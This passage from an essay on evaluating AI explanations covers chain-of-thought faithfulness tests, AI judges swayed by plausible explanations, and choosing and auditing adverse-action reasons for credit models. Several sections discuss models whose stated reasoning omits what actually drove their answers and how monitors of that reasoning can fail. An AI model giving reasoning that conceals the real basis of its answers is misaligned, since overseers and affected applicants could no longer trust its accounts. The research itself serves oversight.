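A language model can also explain another system's behavior, as Claude did for the forest. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such explanations from a survival game called Crafter. They trained one agent to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. A language model then answers questions about the agents, such as why one made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

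To score an answer, an evaluator model turns it into five predictions, each about what the agent will do after a specific change to the game. The researchers then make each change, run the agent, and check whether it behaves as predicted.

| How the language model produced its explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No tools for examining the agent | 14% |
| Tools such as SHAP, in a fixed workflow | 17% |
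| The same, then reflecting on the draft | 18% |
| The same, then testing the draft's claims on the agent | 46% |

In the last row, the language model splits its draft into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the game and running the agent, and removes or rewrites any that fail. Having the model reconsider its draft without running tests didn't help. All four versions scored above 0.8 out of 1 for informativeness and above 0.9 for relevance and fluency, so an evaluator who measured only those qualities would have seen little difference between the versions at 14% and 46%.

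The comparison somewhat favors claim-testing, because the benchmark scores explanations much as claim-testing checks them. The benchmark also tests each explanation on predictions derived from its own claims, so a cautious explanation may get an easier test. Even so, fewer than half the predictions were right.

Kim and colleagues found a problem when they used ordinary classifiers for diabetes, credit and re-arrest. The language model with no tools scored highest, at 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. It could apparently predict the classifiers' outputs from general knowledge, such as that high glucose suggests diabetes. The researchers then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. On the re-arrest data, the score of the model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

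The same problem could affect NSG, which also relies on familiar datasets. Mayne and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the accuracy that predictors achieve without the explanation. But an explanation might still lead a predictor to use medical facts that the tested model happens to use too. A harder test would use a model whose decisions depart from common knowledge.

### Can researchers measure the fidelity of written reasoning?

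Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They want researchers to verify it before relying on it, while continuing to use it for communication and monitoring. The difficulty is how to verify it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) says there is no gold-standard measure, and describes four tests that serve as proxies:

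- **Early answering**: cut the reasoning short and make the model answer.
- **Adding mistakes**: put an error into one step and let the model continue from there.
- **Filler tokens**: replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as rows of dots.
- **Paraphrasing**: reword the beginning and let the model continue.

In the first three tests, an unchanged answer suggests that the model didn't depend on the reasoning. The fourth test keeps the meaning the same, so a changed answer is the bad sign.

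Researchers disagree about which tests work. *CASE* (2026) uses early answering and filler tokens because an earlier comparison had rated them among the most reliable. But *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared such tests with human judgments of whether each chain of thought is faithful. On logic questions, early answering hardly agreed with those judgments, scoring between −0.15 and 0.13 across four models, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The test that adds mistakes to the chain of thought scored somewhat higher, between 0.06 and 0.30.

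*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports an even worse result for a step-removal score on the same benchmark. The evaluator removes one of the $T$ steps at a time and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer $a$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big|P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i)\Big|$$

A high score is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the stated steps. The score's AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for predictions of loan risk) was 0.349. Guessing would give 0.5, so the score usually ranked unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning.

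A likely reason is that a model that can solve a problem can also fill in a missing step. If we delete one line of a long multiplication, a competent model still gets the right product, while a model that worked backward from an answer may need every line to reach it again. Consistent with this, when answers were correct, faithful reasoning scored 0.230 on average, compared with 0.405 for reasoning that annotators considered a rationalization.

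The annotators may also have been wrong. If people can't tell from an explanation's text whether it is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, the annotators' labels may partly measure plausibility. They may have known which answers were wrong, and whether an answer was wrong predicted the "unfaithful" label with an AUROC of 0.696.

The researchers therefore repeated the test without human labels. They compared a model's reasoning on problems it solved only after a hint, which the reasoning never mentioned, with its reasoning on problems it solved unaided. The step-removal score again ranked the two kinds of reasoning in the wrong order more often than not, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for two models. But models can more easily fill in missing steps on problems they can solve unaided. The researchers acknowledge that the result therefore supports their explanation of the reversal more than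 it provides independent evidence. Both models were also small. The results still show that a low step-removal score isn't good evidence that reasoning is unfaithful.

Another common test gives a model a hint and counts its reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that such reasoning may only be incomplete, since a short text can't include everything that affected the answer. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other metrics, more than half of them in some models. Models also became much more likely to mention the hint when allowed more computation, in some settings up to 90% of the time. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is sound, but an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor is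 still a bad one for an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

Hint tests also stop working as models improve. If a model ignores the hint, the test can't show whether the model's reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer, so Mayne and colleagues consider these tests unsuitable for the strongest models.

Some researchers train models to do better on fidelity tests. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), for example, uses a predictor much like the one in NSG. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that gains on one metric may not carry over to others. All these tests also require reasoning that people can see, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

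### Does reasoning generalize to other models?

Pal and colleagues had a separate model delete any statement of the final answer from one model's chain of thought, and then they put the remaining text where another model's own reasoning would go. Sharing reasoning this way raised the models' agreement on medical calculations from 25% to as much as 66%, including agreement on wrong answers.

Sharing reasoning could help or hurt accuracy, depending on which model wrote it. The smallest model got 14% of the problems right with its own reasoning and 26% with GPT-OSS-20B's. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 43% to 24% when it was given the smallest model's reasoning.

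Generalizability normally concerns new cases, but this test keeps the same case and changes only which model reads the explanation. If a lender's model explained why it refused applicant 18, the test would show whether other models, given that explanation, would also refuse applicant 18, but not whether the stated reasons apply to next month's applicants. NSG is closer to the usual meaning because it tests what an explanation reveals about the model's decisions on other cases.

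When Pal and colleagues trained one small model further with reinforcement learning, agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. Some of the agreement may also come from copying, since the last line of arithmetic in a calculation problem can reveal the deleted answer.

In the same study, 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rated reasoning produced in four ways. They gave higher ratings to the kinds that led models to agree more, and the ratings tracked agreement more closely than accuracy. This is weak evidence because there were only four kinds to compare, but it suggests that the test may partly measure how easy reasoning is to follow.

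### Can AI judges replace human raters?

Evaluators can't score a written explanation by its overlap with a box on a photograph, so they usually ask people to rate its plausibility or compare it with an explanation that a person wrote. Both methods take a lot of human effort, so language models are an obvious substitute. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* shows a danger in using them. The researchers gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They varied only the explanation that came with the answer.

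| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, without making them clearly better or worse at telling the two apart. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an evaluator looking only at accuracy would have missed the effect. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better than ordinary justifications.

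Extra text alone did not persuade the judges. Generic filler made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to. Plausible explanations changed even confident verdicts. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had rated "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when filler was added. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Warning judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave only limited and inconsistent protection.

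Whether this makes AI judges unsuitable depends on what they are for. An evaluator who wants to know whether an answer is right can hide the explanation from the judge. A judge that is swayed by plausible text might be realistic for estimating how plausible people will find an explanation, since good arguments for wrong answers persuade people too. But the study didn't compare the judges' verdicts with people's, so it can't show whether the same explanations would sway both.

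AI judges are harder to defend as a measure of fidelity. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels better than any other method, with an AUROC of 0.782. But it judged the reasoning by reading it, so its scores may reflect what people find convincing rather than how the tested model reached its answer. Its AUROC was also lower when the answer was wrong (0.679) than when it was right (0.830), and a misleading explanation does the most harm when the answer is wrong.

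It is safer to ask AI evaluators to predict what the tested model will do, as NSG does, than to ask them to rate that model's explanations. The same is true of human evaluators.

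## How would the criteria be applied to one credit model?

Suppose an American lender uses a black-box model to predict each applicant's risk of default, and refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off. The law requires the lender to give refused applicants its reasons. It also determines what those reasons must describe accurately, which settles part of how to evaluate them.

### What must the lender say?

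The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, and from Regulation B, which implements the act. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. America's Credit Unions points out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that the lender can't just say the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

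The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of the regulation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system:

- must accurately describe factors that the system actually scored, and can't leave out any principal reason
- must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness ("age of automobile", for example)
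- can choose how many reasons to give, though more than four are unlikely to help
- doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough

Lenders can also choose their own method of selecting reasons. The interpretation gives two examples, both of which identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for passing, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Both methods compare the points awarded for each factor, as on a traditional scorecard. A black-box model doesn't award points this way, so the lender needs an explanation method to work out what each factor contributed.

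In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued circulars clarifying that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* observes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents in the same notice without disputing the content of any of them. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discrimination because of its results. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that lenders still have to give reasons and can't treat people differently because of a protected characteristic.

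Congress expected the notices to discourage this kind of discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. That can't work if a lender can substitute a harmless reason for the real one. The notices are also supposed to show applicants where they fell short and help them correct errors in their records.

European law requires more explanation. In case C-203/22 (2025), a phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be.

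### How the bank's researchers choose reasons

Shanklin and colleagues use their analysis of fidelity metrics to examine a procedure that came from industry. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed it while working at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent. It has four steps:

1. Group closely related features into factors that an applicant would recognize, such as several measures of late payment.
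2. Choose an approved profile to compare the applicant with.
3. Start from the approved profile and switch its factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch raises the predicted risk. Average over all possible orders.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The third step, *Baseline Shapley*, uses the Shapley formula, but $v(S)$ is now the model's score for a hybrid application that combines the applicant's values for the factors in $S$ with the approved profile's values for the rest. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the approved profile's score. Nair and colleagues measure scores in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default.

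The demonstration used simulated credit card data. The cut-off for approval was a 25% risk of default, and the approved profile, which took the 75th percentile of each feature, had a risk of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%. A short credit history accounted for 59% of the gap between the applicant's risk and the profile's, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 36%, so those would be the reasons given for the refusal.

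For another refused applicant, the four largest contributions without grouping were 1.85, 1.71, 1.57 and 0.98. All but the third came from measures of late payment, so a notice with four reasons would have listed late payment three times. With grouping, late payments contributed 4.48 and credit history 1.79. Grouping also avoids some impossible hybrids, such as an applicant with overdue accounts but no overdue debt.

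### Which choices does the law support?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the applicant should be compared with someone near the cut-off. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, one of the CFPB's examples uses applicants who only just passed, and people who want to qualify need to know how they fell short of the standard for approval. The bank's procedure allows this comparison, but a profile with a 1.6% risk is far from a 25% cut-off.

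This still leaves open which near-passing applicants to use. Sudjianto, who also worked on the bank's procedure, and Burakov tested two options on simulated credit records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). Their model refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people just inside the cut-off, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true formula for default risk changed it for only about 7%.

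The table shows how much each factor contributed to one applicant's refusal. The applicant had a seriously overdue account, was using 53% of their credit limit, and had a credit history of more than 24 years.

| Factor | Compared with random near-passing applicants | Compared with similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Use of revolving credit, such as credit cards | −0.07 | 1.14 |
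| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record, such as a bankruptcy | −0.13 | 0.00 |

People in the random group also used 53% of their credit on average, so credit use couldn't explain why they passed and the applicant didn't. People in the similar group all had late payments too, but used only 27% of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

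With the random group, a notice giving two reasons would list late payments and "length of credit history". Almost anyone would take the second to mean that the history was too short, but it counted against the applicant because it was long. The researchers had built an odd interaction into their simulation, in which a new credit file lowers the risk of people who use a lot of credit, so the notice would be accurate but misleading. Nair and colleagues recommend constraining credit models so that such factors can only push risk in the expected direction, which would prevent this problem.

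The law also doesn't settle how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a model in which a short history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 evenly, giving history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But fixing either the history or the credit use would remove the whole 4. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

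Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case. But it would miss a penalty that *either* of two problems can trigger, just as occlusion attributed nothing to either kind of missed payment in the made-up credit model. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. A lender that uses Shapley contributions needs to explain why dividing responsibility among factors is the right way to choose what to tell applicants.

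### Testing whether the notice is true

The evaluator first has to write down what the lender is claiming. A notice gives no amounts, so testing whether the Shapley contributions have the right size is of little use. If the notice gives two reasons, the claim might be that changing those two factors to resemble those of applicants who only just passed would have lowered the predicted risk more than changing any other two factors in the same way.

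This is a form of comprehensiveness in which the replacement values come from near-passing applicants. Six factors form only 15 pairs, so the evaluator can try them all. Testing every combination of factors against 50 near-passing applicants takes 64 × 50 = 3,200 queries per refusal, which an outside auditor could run without seeing inside the model.

The choice of claim also takes a side on the question that Shanklin and colleagues leave open. In their imaginary model, the pairs rank as follows:

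| Factors named | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Late payments, and either history or credit use | 7 |
| Inquiries, and either history or credit use | 6.5 |
| Late payments and inquiries (the Shapley choice) | 5.5 |
| History and credit use | 4 |

The pair of reasons in the Shapley notice does worse than four of the other five pairs. But if the lender gives three reasons, the Shapley method adds history or credit use to the list, and replacing all three removes the entire 9.5. Since the CFPB considers up to four reasons reasonable, the lender could avoid the conflict here by giving a third reason.

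The evaluator should report how often the notice names the best pair, how far the named pair falls short when it isn't the best, and how often replacing the named factors turns the refusal into an approval. The evaluator should compare these figures with those for two controls, a notice that names factors at random and a stock notice that gives everyone the same common reasons. Late payments were the leading reason for 57% of the refusals in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, so a stock notice that listed them first could get the leading reason right more than half the time without the lender looking at the application.

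The evaluator should also choose the near-passing applicants independently of the lender. Otherwise the test can't detect whether the lender chose a convenient comparison. The evaluator could run the test with both random and similar people and report how many notices change, to show how much the results depend on this choice.

### Testing whether the reasons hold for similar applicants

Hybrid applications may not resemble real ones, so the next test uses real applicants whose data wasn't used to build the model or the notice. Suppose the lender gave late payments and credit use as its reasons for refusing someone. The evaluator finds people who are similar to that applicant on the other four factors and picks out two groups. People in the first group are as good on the two named factors as those who barely passed, and people in the second are as bad as the refused applicant. If the reasons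 are correct, the model should approve most of the first group and refuse most of the second.

The evaluator reports the difference between the two approval rates, along with the number of people in each group. A high approval rate in the first group means little by itself when the model approves 80% of everyone. As a control, the evaluator repeats the test with two factors that the notice didn't name, which should produce a smaller difference.

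The evaluator's definition of "similar" matters. Sudjianto and Burakov warn, in discussing a related measure, that selecting people by their similarity on every factor can also select on the factor under study. They also found that a standard measure of similarity was much too loose. It spread its weight over the equivalent of at least 5,992 of about 8,700 defaulters, so it hardly singled out similar people. A stricter version used the equivalent of 110 to 814 and was more accurate, but very strict matching left too few people and the errors grew again.

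The evaluator can also check whether similar refused applicants get the same reasons, which Yang and colleagues would call robustness. This check needs a control too, because two refused applicants picked at random would share a leading reason about 40% of the time, given how common each one was in the simulation.

None of these tests shows that the reasons predict who will repay, and the law doesn't require that. A lender can check this with Sudjianto and Burakov's *conditional weight of evidence*, which measures how much a factor changes the odds of default once everything else about the applicant is known. For example, if learning about someone's credit use raises their risk from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the weight of evidence is $\ln 2.25 = 0.81$. For the applicant with the long credit history, late payments and credit use were both substantial evidence of default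 (2.01 and 1.05), while the length of the history was almost none (0.04). Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this quantity is not itself a reason for refusal, because a model can penalize an applicant for something that is only weak evidence of default.

### Testing whether applicants can use the notice

Amarasinghe and colleagues list what a realistic study needs: the real task, real data, real users, and enough cases and the right comparisons to isolate the effect of the explanation. The users here are people who apply for credit, not loan officers or data scientists. Sending false reasons to real applicants would be wrong as well as illegal, so volunteers who have recently applied for credit could work with someone else's file. The evaluator would randomly assign them to see one of four things:

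- a refusal with no reasons
- the bare names of the factors, which is all the law requires
- the factors with a comparison, such as "You were using 53% of your credit limit. Similar applicants who just passed used 27% on average"
- a placebo notice that names random factors

Everyone then does the same three tasks. First, they say which of two changes to the file would lower the predicted risk more, and whether each named factor was too high or too low. Second, they look for a mistake that the researchers planted in the credit report, such as a doubled card balance. Third, they choose one realistic thing to do before reapplying. The evaluator can score the first and third tasks by running the changed application through the model.

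For each group, the evaluator reports the share of correct answers, the share of people who found the mistake, and the average fall in predicted risk from the action people chose. Results for mistakes in named and unnamed factors should be reported separately, because a notice might help people find mistakes in the factors it names but distract them from mistakes in the others. The study would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. The evaluator should also ask how clear and helpful the notice seemed, but only as a supplement, since people may rate the placebo highly too.

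Whether applicants understand a notice and whether they can act on it need separate scores. Most of the gap for Nair and colleagues' first applicant came from a short credit history, so that applicant could understand the notice perfectly and still have little to do except wait.

### A weighted sum or a minimum?

Suppose the lender has tested two explanation methods and converted the results to scores between 0 and 1. These numbers are only illustrative:

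| | Generalizability | Fidelity | Persuasibility | Equal weights | Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.667 | **0.73** |
| Method B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | **0.733** | 0.72 |

With the weighted sum that Yang and colleagues suggest, B wins if the weights are equal, but A wins if generalizability gets half the weight. A's win is very sensitive to the weights. With fidelity kept at 0.3, shifting weight from generalizability to persuasibility so that generalizability drops from 0.5 to 0.47 makes B the winner again.

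The winner can also depend on how the evaluator scales the scores. Suppose persuasibility is the share of yes-or-no questions that people answered correctly. A's score of 0.5 is then no better than guessing. If we rescale persuasibility so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, A gets 0 and B gets 0.6. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the totals become 0.63 for A and 0.68 for B, so B now wins even though the notices haven't changed.

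The alternative is to require a minimum fidelity before considering the other criteria. With a minimum of 0.65, A is rejected, however well it does on them. This fits the law better, because a lender has to describe the factors accurately and can't make up for a false reason by explaining it clearly. Applicants also can't protect themselves, since they can't tell that a clear notice is false.

The choice of minimum is also somewhat arbitrary, since a score of 0.649 is not meaningfully worse than 0.651. The controls provide a better starting point than a round number, and a method should at least clearly beat the stock notice. An average fidelity of 0.7 might mean that every notice is slightly off or that 30% of them are plainly wrong, and the duty to be accurate applies to each notice. The lender should therefore also set a minimum for individual notices and have someone review any that fail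 before they go out.

A weighted sum makes sense when a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, and when the people affected have some say in the weights. A lender choosing training material for its loan officers might reasonably prefer A, accepting a less accurate description of the model in return for lessons that hold up better on new borrowers.

Among methods accurate enough for the notices, the one that helps applicants most best serves the law's educational purpose. B is the better choice if the minimum accuracy is 0.7 or lower, because either both methods qualify and B is more useful, or only B qualifies. If the minimum is above 0.7, neither qualifies, and the lender needs a better explanation method or a model that it can explain.
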